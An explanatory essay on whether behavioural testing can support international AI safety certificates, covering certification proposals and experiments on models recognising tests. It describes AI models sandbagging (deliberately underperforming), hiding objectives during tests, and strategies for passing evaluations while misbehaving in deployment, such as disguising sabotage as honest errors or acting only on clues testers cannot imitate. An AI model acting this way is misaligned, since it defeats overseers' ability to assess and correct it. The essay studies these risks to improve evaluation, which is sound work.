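# Whether behavioural testing can still support international AI safety certificates

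## What a safety certificate would assert, and why test recognition matters

An AI safety certificate is a recognised body's formal statement that the evidence for a safety claim about an AI system meets a stated standard. It becomes international when several states accept it, so that a regulator in one country can rely on an examination done in another. As of October 2026, no such certificate appears to exist for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. However, researchers and the heads of three leading AI companies have proposed bodies that could issue one.

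Most of the evidence for a certificate would come from behavioural tests, which assess a model only by what it outputs or does in a set situation. Engineers have long certified things this way. A steel beam, for example, bends by the same amount under a test load as under a lorry of the same weight. But frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some act differently when they do. AI governance researchers disagree about how much a certificate can still rely on such tests.

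### What certification is for

A developer knows far more about its model than a customer or a foreign government does, and outsiders cannot easily check its claims. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) presents certification as a way to narrow this gap. It gives developers a reason to adopt good practice and everyone else some reason to believe that developers have done so.

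Every certificate has a claim, a standard of proof that the evidence must meet, and a certifier that examines the evidence and can issue, limit or withdraw the certificate. Other people rely on the certificate without repeating the examination. For example, an airline that buys an aircraft trusts that somebody competent has loaded that model's wings until they broke, and would have refused the certificate if they had failed too early.

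Reliance on a certificate matters more between states than within one, because few states can examine a frontier model themselves. When the American company Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States with access to assess its safety, according to Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis. She adds that governments don't want to depend on either the companies' own claims or classified American assessments. An international certificate would give them an alternative, but if the certifier's evidence were misleading, every state that relied on it would be wrong at once, and most would have no examination of their own that might reveal the error.

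Cihon and colleagues warn that certification programmes commonly fail in two ways. A developer may display the certificate without doing what it stands for, or the programme may miss its goal. Test recognition can cause the second failure even when everybody is honest. A developer can run every test a standard requires and report every result, and the results can still give a false picture of how the model will act once people use it.

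### The claims a certificate could make

The claim "this model is safe" is too vague to certify. The claims a certifier could examine vary widely, and some are not about a model at all.

| Claim | Invented example | What the certifier examines |
|---|---|---|
| A capability is present | The model can find and exploit flaws in common software | The model |
| A capability is absent | The model cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen | The model |
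| A misbehaviour is rare | In office work the model deceives its user in fewer than one task in 10,000 | The model, in conditions like its real use |
| There is no hidden objective | The model pursues no goal that its developer did not intend | The model, including what causes its behaviour |
| The developer follows sound procedures | The company tests every model before release and reports incidents promptly | The company |
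| A country regulates adequately | National law meets agreed minimum standards and the regulator enforces it | The state |

The presence of a capability is the easiest of these to show. A model that writes a working attack on a piece of software can write one, whatever it believed about the situation. Its absence is much harder to show, because the certifier has to rule out that someone with better prompts, better tools or further training would get the model to do what it failed to do in the test.

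Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology does not show that it can help a novice build a weapon. A certifier would want to use the first claim, which holds only if the model performed as well as it could on the test.

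To support a claim that some misbehaviour is rare, a test has to resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as the difference between how often a model shows a behaviour in test-like conditions and how often it does so in conditions like real use. If that difference is unknown, a low rate in the test is weak evidence of a low rate outside it.

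The claim that a model has no hidden objective is about why the model behaves as it does. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) sort claims by the evidence they need. They rate behavioural evidence as sufficient to show that a capability is present or to set bounds on bias and robustness, but not to show the absence of deception or a hidden objective. For those claims, they also ask for evidence from inside the model.

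The last two claims in the table avoid much of this difficulty because a certifier can check them by reading a company's records and questioning its staff, so the verdict depends less on how a model behaves in a test. Cihon and colleagues favour criteria of this kind, such as ethics training for developers, partly because technical criteria go out of date as the technology changes. But these claims are weaker, since a careful company or one in a well-regulated country can still release a dangerous model. The less directly a claim concerns the model, the easier it is to establish, but the less a foreign government can learn from it about the system its hospitals are about to install.

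Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views of who has to prove what. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". A certificate fits the second view more naturally, because the applicant asks for it and a certifier that has merely found nothing wrong may not yet have enough evidence to sign.

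### Who would issue it

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states found an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries, leaving individual companies and models to national regulators. States would agree on minimum standards, and each state would apply them to the developers on its territory. A jurisdiction could be denied a certificate because its rules are too lax or because it does not enforce them, according to the summary of the plan in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack).

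Certified states would penalise uncertified jurisdictions by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include their AI, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. The IAIO could make these bans a condition of certification. Enforcement would then be the default, and states would have to act together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues draw on the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

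Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators to international inspectors largely because states with leading developers fear that inspection would spread those developers' secrets. Their plan leaves out systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which they expect to need a separate regulatory approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions for defence and national security recurring across its sample.

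An IAIO certificate would still depend indirectly on tests of models. A national regulator needs some basis for allowing a model onto the market, and Trager and colleagues ask states to seek consensus on model evaluations as well as rules.

More recent proposals would test the model itself. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an American standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by the industry. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices brokers in the United States. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective, every frontier model would have to pass it before being deployed in the American market, including foreign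 and openly published models. The body would revise its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped it would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Some of the tests in Hassabis's plan would look for signs of deception or attempts to get round safety guardrails, which a model could suppress while it is being tested. He also wants the body to "eventually" write its own held-out tests, which developers would not see in advance. These are meant to prevent overfitting, where a model does well because its training has fitted it to the test. Keeping the tests secret helps with overfitting but does not stop a model from recognising an unfamiliar test as a test.

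In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compares frontier models to aircraft and wants a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. The testers could be a public agency or private firms authorised and inspected by the government. Amodei writes mainly about American policy, though he considers most of his recommendations relevant elsewhere. In August he also backed creating a body like FINRA (Fortune, 2026), so his position is closer to Hassabis's than the two analogies suggest.

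Sam Altman of OpenAI has the most openly international plan of the three. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a forum that would set accepted standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which compares the three plans, this forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards. The article also reports a concern that the rules under all three plans could protect the companies that asked for them, because small developers may be unable to afford a complicated certification process that large ones can.

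None of this yet amounts to an international certificate. G7 leaders discussed a standards forum with AI executives in June 2026. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, an OpenAI representative described the result to reporters as agreement around the idea of trying to create one. In July the White House was reviewing a proposal modelled on FINRA, according to a Bloomberg report that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. An American certificate would become international only if other states agreed to accept it.

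The closest thing to a shared system is the Appia Foundation, whose formation the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 17 June. Appia plans to turn international standards into criteria that third parties can check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the aim as producing evidence that different institutions and countries can reuse. The criteria would be useful groundwork, but they would not by themselves establish whether a model is safe. Meanwhile, Japan, the European Union, the United States and the United Nations are each pursuing their own efforts, and CEPA's article calls the result "a cacophony rather than solutions".

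### What test recognition does to the evidence

*Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien's report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides behavioural tests into two broad kinds. Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model can do, and tests of propensity measure what it tends to do. A hacking exercise is a capability test, while a propensity test might give the model a chance to deceive its user or resist being shut down, and record whether it does.

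Suppose a certifier places a model in a simulated payments office, where it has an administrator's password and a message saying that staff will replace it on Friday. The model never misuses the password in 200 runs. In some runs, it writes in its reasoning that the office seems to have no real customers and that this is probably a test. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*, and it is *verbalised* when the model writes it down. In other runs the model writes nothing like this, but researchers find signs of the same recognition in its internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it runs. This is *unverbalised* evaluation awareness. The certifier then gives the model fifty hacking problems. It can solve forty but solves only twelve, because it has reasoned that a high score would delay its release. This is *sandbagging*, which means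 deliberately performing below one's ability in a test.

The remark about customers doesn't prove misconduct, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. The 200 clean runs may be good evidence of the model's character, but they would look the same if it behaved well only because of the test. Seth and Sankarapu's central argument is that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it. Similarly, a score of twelve out of fifty on the hacking problems is consistent with either a weak model or a strong one that held back. Repeating the same test does not distinguish between these possibilities.

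None of this requires a view on whether models are conscious. Vishwarupe and colleagues are concerned that the test setting now influences models' behaviour, by whatever mechanism, and they say they do not call models "aware" in any philosophically loaded sense.

O'Brien describes two things that may happen if nobody notices that a model behaves differently when tested. A developer may release the model with too few safeguards because its dangerous abilities never appeared in testing. Or a company may give it wide access to sensitive systems because it cooperated during testing, even though it does not continue to cooperate afterwards. An international certificate would spread either mistake to other countries that relied on it.

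The most experienced government testers doubted certification early on. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Scholefield and colleagues date to 2024, called the science "too nascent" for independent tests to act as certification, by which the institute meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. The institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out anything close to the full capabilities a well-motivated user might reach. It was also concerned that AI systems might in future be manipulated to fail particular tests, which is close to sandbagging. The institute added a note to the post after changing its name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025, and the sentence about certification was still there in July 2026.

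The institute still saw value in independent tests as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses, useful for checking companies' claims and helping developers improve their safeguards. CEPA's article reports that the institute has since tested more than 30 frontier models and found major safety gaps in every leading model it examined, though it has no power to impose decisions on companies or governments. Finding a gap shows that something is present, but a certificate would often have to assert that something is absent.

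### The two positions

Sceptics hold that behavioural tests, however well designed, cannot support the most important claims a certificate might make, such as that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept these tests for narrower, less consequential claims. For the most serious ones they want evidence from a model's internal workings, though they say the methods for obtaining it are not yet mature enough to support those claims on their own.

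Others hold that test recognition limits what a behavioural test can show but doesn't make the test worthless. Vishwarupe and colleagues would keep the tests and restrict each claim to what the test conditions support. O'Brien would add readable model reasoning, deeper access for independent testers and stronger safeguards after release. A certifier who took this view could ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case would combine behavioural tests with *interpretability* (the study of a model's internal computations), *control measures* meant to prevent serious harm even from a misaligned model, and monitoring of the model in real use.

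## What a passed test can prove in theory

The sceptics base their case on Seth and Sankarapu's point that good test results cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model hiding one would produce the same results.

Systems that behave differently under test existed before language models. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and switched the engine to a low-emission mode, so the cars looked clean in the laboratory. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses the scandal to show that a system can defeat a test merely by behaving as if it were reasoning about the test.

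### What identical results rule out

Seth and Sankarapu argue that more skilful questioning does not solve this. It may reveal abilities that a less skilful test would miss, but a model that suppresses an objective under it still leaves the same trace as a model with nothing to suppress.

They do accept behavioural evidence for claims about outputs, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability, where a tester can decide in advance which outputs to count. A hidden objective is a cause of outputs, and different causes can produce the same outputs.

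Seth and Sankarapu also accept tests for narrow limits on capability, but reject them for "bounded catastrophic capability". This distinction is harder to justify, since a model can underperform in either kind of test. The two claims differ in how much harm a wrong answer would do, which is a good reason to demand more proof of the more serious one, but the test results are equally ambiguous for both.

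The argument assumes that the model acts differently in tests and in real use, that this difference conceals a property that matters, and that the certifier has only behaviour to go on. A model that cannot tell tests from real use at all can reliably keep an objective out of its test results only by also keeping it out of its real work.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues mathematically that a hypothesis about a model's alignment is verifiable only if no other hypothesis would produce the same pattern of test results. Testing is always finite, and the model's behaviour may depend on any signal that is even loosely correlated with testing, such as the structure of the prompts. If models are also flexible enough to behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, a perfect score shows only that a model complies under those tests, which is also true of some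 models that do not comply elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can still find concrete failures and set limits on behaviour in the conditions tested.

This definition of verification is stricter than a certifier needs, because a test fails to meet it if even one other hypothesis fits the results, however improbable. A lift that has carried a thousand loads safely could still have a cable that will snap on the next trip. Inspectors approve lifts anyway because they have good reasons to think that lifts that dangerous are rare.

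Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators were routinely catching hidden objectives before release without any internal evidence. If identical test results settled the question as a matter of logic, no track record could change the answer. The practical dispute is therefore about how often a model with a hidden objective would pass the tests.

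The argument alone does not favour internal evidence either. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a developer could train a model to show a convincing internal signal that plays no part in keeping it safe. Kovařík and colleagues expect that advanced systems might also make internal evidence less informative, though they think this may be harder than deceiving a standard benchmark. A misaligned model with clean internal readings is as conceivable as one with clean test results, so the case for internal evidence must rest on how much harder those readings are to fake than test results.

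### The evaluation differential

The evaluation differential makes the problem measurable. Vishwarupe and colleagues write it as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions and P_D is its rate in conditions like real use. If the behaviour is a bad one, a negative differential is the dangerous kind, because the model does it more often in use than in tests. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model might write code equally well in both settings but deceive people in only one. The scoring has to stay the same across the two. If a judge marks identical answers more harshly in one setting, the differential will partly measure the judge.

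Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an averaged score cannot reveal the differential. One model might always show the behaviour in test-like conditions and never in conditions like real use, while another shows it half the time in both. An evaluator who draws equally on the two settings and reports one average gives both models a score of 1/2, although the differential is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Running the evaluation more times would make the average more precise but would not distinguish the two models.

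An evaluator can still measure the differential by reporting the two rates separately and subtracting one from the other, so the proof is narrower than it may sound. The hard part is building conditions close enough to real use for P_D to be meaningful. Ordinary benchmarks do not attempt this, so they measure only P_T.

Vishwarupe and colleagues then sort safety claims into four classes by what is left of each claim after accounting for the differential.

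| Class | Typical claim | What a certifier can still assert |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The model can do a certain thing, or it misbehaves no more in use than in tests that are known to provoke misbehaviour | The claim, within the conditions tested |
| Degraded | The behaviour occurs at a certain rate in real use | A range of plausible rates, or a limit on one side if the direction of the differential is known |
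| Inverted | The rate in real use stays within a limit, but the differential is large enough to push it over | Only the result in test-like conditions |
| Undetermined | Any claim whose differential nobody can estimate | A weakened claim, with a statement of what evidence is missing |

The paper's example of an inverted claim concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. A test finds scheming in 5% of cases, and the safety claim is that the rate in real use does not exceed 10%. Suppose other evidence puts the differential, the test rate minus the rate in use, at −20 percentage points. The rate in use is then 5 − (−20) = 25%, or two and a half times the limit. Any differential below −5 points would make the claim false.

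Partial recognition could produce exactly these figures. Suppose a model schemes in a quarter of the tasks it takes to be real, never schemes in a test it recognises, and recognises four tests in five. It will scheme in a quarter of the remaining fifth, which is 5% of all the tests. To recover the true rate, an evaluator would need some way to tell which tests the model had failed to recognise. The rate in those tests alone would be close to 25%, provided they were otherwise typical.

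The classes are useful because they prevent a certifier from treating an unknown differential as zero without saying so. They add no new evidence, since anyone who knows both the test result and the differential already knows the rate in use. Some claims may stay undetermined permanently, because certain tasks, such as competitive benchmarks, have no real-use version to compare with the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat an undetermined claim as weakened until someone supplies the missing evidence, so a developer cannot keep a strong claim by declining to measure.

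### How far a pass should change a certifier's mind

Since a pass can't establish with certainty that a model is aligned, a certifier can ask how much it lowers the probability of misalignment. That depends on the detection rate, which is the probability that the assessment finds misalignment if the model is misaligned.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are misaligned. The certifier cannot tell which ones, so before testing, each model has a 5% probability of being misaligned. Assume also that all 950 aligned models pass the assessment.

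| Detection rate | Misaligned models caught | Misaligned models that pass | Probability of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 5 | 5 in 955, or about 0.5% |
| 20% | 10 | 40 | 40 in 990, or about 4% |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 in 1,000, or 5% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of misalignment after a passed test. If p is the probability before the test and d is the detection rate, the probability after a pass is p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p). A certifier who starts at 5% and wants to get down to 0.1% needs a detection rate of about 98%.

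The starting probability also matters. After a pass from the assessment with a 90% detection rate, a government that began at 50% would still be at about 9%, while one that began at 5% would be at 0.5%, even though both had reasoned correctly from the same assessment. This suggests that an international certificate should include the detection rate alongside the verdict, so that each state can combine it with its own starting probability.

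A long run of clean results can make testing seem almost certain to catch a misaligned system. Kovařík and colleagues consider a coding assistant that has a 50% probability of being misaligned and, if misaligned, plants a security flaw in 1% of its tasks. A company gives it 1,000 tests and finds no flaws. A misaligned assistant would pass all of them less than once in 20,000 attempts, so the company can feel very safe.

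The calculation assumes that the assistant plants flaws at the same rate whether or not it is being tested. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. Only 100 of the 1,000 tests can catch it, so it passes 37% of the time, and the probability of misalignment after a pass rises to about 27%. To restore the original level of confidence, the company would need ten times as many tests. Even that assumes the tests it recognises are a random subset. If the assistant recognises every test that offers it a serious chance to do harm, more tests of the same kind will not help.

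Tests can also miss a failure just because it is rare. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many tests it takes to encounter a rare trigger for bad behaviour. If the trigger occurs in a fraction ε of tests and the tester accepts a probability η of never encountering it, the tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests. For a 95% chance of encountering a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 tests, that is about 30,000 tests. By similar arithmetic, a certificate stating that a model deceives its user in fewer than one office task in 10,000 would need about 30,000 clean runs to support it at 95% confidence. The 200 clean runs in the simulated payments office would support a limit of only about 1.5%, and only for conditions like those in the simulation.

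The greatest danger comes from a trigger that is rare in tests but common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. If a trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 test cases, there is a 90% chance that a random sample of 1,000 will not include it. If the same trigger appeared in half of real uses and always caused harm, no method of estimating the risk from those tests could guarantee an average error below about 11 percentage points.

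These limits assume that the tester draws cases at random and has no data from real use. In the case of the car, the obvious remedy is to test it in snow. The unavoidable error that Srivastava can prove is far smaller when the tester can choose each question based on earlier answers. The large gap returns only under a cryptographic assumption that lets the deployment environment contain a secret the tester lacks.

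Researchers cannot get the detection rate from this mathematics or from a passed test. They can try to estimate it by planting known faults in models and counting how many of them investigators find, but planted faults may be easier or harder to find than those that arise naturally.

### Testing a strategic model

The discussion so far has mostly been about a model with a fixed tendency to misbehave, like a faulty part. A model that works out what a test is for may adapt its behaviour to it, and the detection rate then depends on how the certifier designs the test.

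Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, asks what a tester has to assume for each kind of evaluation to be reliable. A tester who only sets tasks and watches has to assume that the model is not gaming the evaluation. Training the model on the task first allows a weaker assumption. To find out whether a model can learn enough to help develop a biological weapon, for example, a tester could write a set of questions, train the model on a random selection and test it on the rest. If the model deliberately gave wrong answers, training would tend to remove the habit. The model could prevent this only by influencing how training changes it, which Hubinger calls *gradient hacking* and expects to remain difficult until models are well beyond human ability.

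Sometimes nobody can write good example answers, so the tester can only reward the model when it succeeds. This is less reliable because a model could avoid ever succeeding, leaving nothing to reward. Hubinger calls this *exploration hacking*.

Both methods mainly show what a model can do after training on a task, which helps against sandbagging. They do not show what the model would choose to do without that training, so they are little help in detecting hidden objectives. A certifier could use them to support the claim that a dangerous capability is absent, if the developer let the certifier train the model. For alignment, Hubinger hopes for evaluations based on understanding how a model works, but he puts three question marks where the key assumption should be. He advises against building plain behavioural tests into regulation.

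Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out how a strategic model would behave in a given test. In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and will release it for 10,000 real tasks only if the tests reveal no planted flaws. If the assistant can always tell tests from real tasks, and its objective concerns only the real ones, its best plan is to write clean code during the tests and plant flaws afterwards. A pass then leaves the probability of misalignment at 50%. The tests can still show that the assistant is capable of at least what it did in them.

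If the model cannot tell tests from real use, it has to sabotage both at the same rate. A high rate would almost certainly get it rejected, and a rate of zero would achieve nothing. If writing clean code in real use is worth the same to the model as staying unreleased, its best rate is about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing and, if released, plants about ten flaws in its 10,000 real tasks.

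A pass would therefore leave about a 27% probability that the assistant is misaligned, much higher than in the simple calculation. But a misaligned assistant that passed would also do less damage than one with a fixed 1% rate, which would have planted about 100 flaws. A longer examination would hardly change how often it catches a misaligned assistant, though it would reduce the sabotage rate further, to about one task in 10,000 if there were 10,000 tests.

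In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) analyse a misaligned model that would rather stay unreleased than behave well in use. Such a model benefits from release only if it misbehaves fairly often, so it cannot avoid detection by misbehaving only rarely. If it gains as much from a bad action in use as it loses from a good one, it will behave well less than half the time and pass ten tests less than once in 2,000 attempts. With enough tests, the examiner is almost certain to catch it.

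The result is very different if the misaligned model would rather be released and behave well than stay unreleased. As long as it cannot tell tests from real use, it always behaves well, so no behavioural test exposes it. A certificate stating that the model rarely misbehaves would be true, at least until the model learned to recognise real use, but one stating that it has no hidden objective would be false.

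Most models probably recognise some tests and miss others. Chen and colleagues prove that the examiner can still catch the model that would rather stay unreleased, provided that every clue it might find in real use also appears in some of the tests. The model must misbehave fairly often after at least one clue, because otherwise it would gain nothing from release. Since that clue also appears in some tests, enough tests will reveal the misbehaviour. For example, if the clue appears in one test in 100 and the model misbehaves half the time when it sees it, a thousand tests would catch the model more than 99% of the time.

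This protection fails if real use contains something that a tester cannot imitate. In an extreme example that Hubinger borrows from the researcher Paul Christiano, a model misbehaves only after seeing the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be too hard to factor. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but a tester could not produce them, so the model would pass every test. In Hubinger's view, because some things are easier to check than to produce, a sufficiently cautious model will always be able to recognise tests better than an evaluator can disguise them.

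Kovařík and colleagues think the contest between testers and models is less settled, because AI will help people build realistic tests as well as help models recognise them. A cautious model that misbehaves only when it has overwhelming proof that a situation is real will also behave well in nearly all of its real work. Ordinary clues that a situation is real are a bigger worry. In the payments office, for instance, the model might be able to confirm a transfer on an outside website that the tester does not control.

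If clues like this are common in real use, a task without one is probably a test. Kovařík and colleagues find that the model's best plan may then be to behave well unless it sees a clue. A model that follows this plan passes every test, so further tests add no information. If instead only tests contain giveaways, a task without one looks real, so the model misbehaves and a realistic test can catch it. An obviously artificial test wastes effort, but it does less damage than a clue in real use that no test contains. Kovařík and colleagues mention restricting real use to inputs that match the tests as one response. A certificate could do this by covering only those uses.

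These results also depend on the model not remembering earlier tests, which an examiner can usually ensure by starting each test with a fresh copy. Chen and colleagues show that if the model does remember, and the examiner can only vary the number of tests at random, a clean record leaves the examiner's original estimate of misalignment unchanged. This is because a misaligned model can behave well until the last possible test is over, when it knows that the next task is real. The scheme can still work if the examiner commits in advance to releasing the model at a randomly chosen point, even one where a misaligned model would be certain to misbehave, but a safety body is unlikely to promise that.

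The examiner also has to recognise misconduct when it happens. Kovařík and colleagues point out that if a misaligned model can do harm in a way that looks like good work, it will always prefer this to real compliance, and the tests will not reveal the harm. Honest mistakes are also a problem, because the examiners in these theoretical models generally reject a system after a single bad action. An aligned assistant that makes a mistake in one task in 1,000 would fail an examination of 1,000 tasks 63% of the time. A certifier would have to tolerate some errors to avoid rejecting good models, and a strategic model could disguise its sabotage as such errors.

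### Models with no reason to hide

These strategies apply only if hiding would help the model achieve its objective. If it would not, a model that recognises a test may behave as it would have anyway, and its results are then as informative as those of a model that did not recognise the test.

But behaviour can differ between tests and real use without any motive to deceive. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to eliminate those that replicated quickly. The researchers checked replication rates only during particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly at all other times. The selection process favoured whatever passed the check, and training that rewards models for doing well in recognisable safety tests could have a similar effect.

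A certifier who assumes that a model has no reason to hide therefore needs evidence for that too. Hubinger argues that this evidence must come from outside the tests in question, since a model that was gaming them could also make itself look as if it was not. Kovařík and colleagues would accept compelling evidence that a model's abilities are too limited for strategic behaviour, as long as nothing else, such as selection during training, could have the same effect as that behaviour.

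## Experiments on whether models recognise tests and act differently

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a model has a reason to hide something, but they can measure how often models recognise tests and whether recognition changes their behaviour. A certifier needs both measurements, because recognition alone does not make a test misleading.

### Asking models to spot a test

The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues did this in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. The models answered up to five closed questions about each transcript, such as whether somebody would use the output or only score it. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

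Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model. To do this, they tried every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20 on a fifth of the transcripts. Using the same questions for every model would have understated some models' ability, because questions that work well for one model can do little better than chance for another.

The results are AUROC scores. An AUROC is roughly the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, and Google's improved from 0.76 to 0.87 between one version and the next.

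A model can get a high AUROC and still often mistake real use for a test, as long as it rates actual tests as even more likely to be tests. In another part of the study, six models judged real coding sessions, and about half of their answers classified the sessions as tests. A model that makes this mistake might behave well in much of its real work because it thinks somebody may be grading it.

Li and colleagues found a flaw that may affect earlier studies too. About 11% of the variation in real transcripts' scores depended on which model had written them, and all six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as most like real use. A model asked to tell tests from another model's real conversations may therefore be reacting partly to the other model's style. Replacing the last few replies with the judge's own writing did not remove the effect. Real transcripts from the judge's own model family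 would be better, but an independent certifier would often have to get them from the developer.

The study treats its results as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

Smaller open models are worse at recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. On chat transcripts, 24 of them did better than chance. The best, the Chinese model Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17. A tenfold increase in size raised it by only about 0.07, and letting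 a model reason before answering made no reliable difference.

Much of this skill came from knowing what benchmarks look like. Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts in which format and purpose varied independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Google's Gemma 2 9B, which had seemed a fairly good detector, dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 because it classified almost anything in benchmark format as a test.

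A certifier may not be able to prevent recognition by making tests look less like benchmarks. After rewrites that pushed models' own answers about which prompts were tests below chance, a simple classifier reading their internal activations still separated tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.98. The activations apparently still contained the information, although the models did not use it when answering. But such a classifier can also rely on format, as Nayan and colleagues note of earlier work, so its near-perfect score may overstate how well the models represent a prompt's purpose.

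### Counting recognition when nobody asks

Researchers check whether a model has recognised a test by looking for signs in its *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes before answering) or in its internal states, rather than by asking it during the test.

The table below includes figures for OpenAI's o3 from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya published on OpenAI's research blog in March 2026. The trade news site Forkast reported Apollo Research's counts for two later OpenAI models. Apollo tests models for scheming. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by cheema (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures for Mythos 5.2 and earlier Claude models from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.

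| Model | What researchers counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Runs of scheming tests in which it reasoned about being evaluated | Up to a third | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verbalised awareness, earlier and later in training | 20%, then 80% | Li and colleagues |
| o3 | Verbalised awareness in alignment tests, earlier and later in training | 2%, then 20.6% | OpenAI |
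| A GPT-5.5 checkpoint, then GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples with verbalised awareness of an alignment test | 43%, then 16% | Forkast |
| Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which internal signs of recognition seemed to shape a choice | 32%, 35%, 36% and 43% | cheema |
| ChatGPT in real use | Replies that contained reasoning about grading or oversight | About 0.03% | OpenAI |

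Each row has its own tests and definitions, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In most rows, the figures rise. Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The two are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI similarly found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

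In real use, OpenAI checked flagged examples by hand and confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, its coding tool. In *EvalDetectBench*, by contrast, models labelled about half of real coding sessions as tests. They had been asked to choose between "test" and "real use", which may have made them suspicious. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues used AUROC, which is unaffected if the question raises suspicion equally for tests and real transcripts.

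### Recognition that a model does not write down

OpenAI calls reasoning about how one is graded or overseen *metagaming*, a broader category than evaluation awareness. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. In one test, o3 had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, but reasoned that somebody would see the code run and decided to obey. Such reasoning would be worrying in real use too, because a model that obeys only when it expects to be caught may disobey when it thinks nobody will notice.

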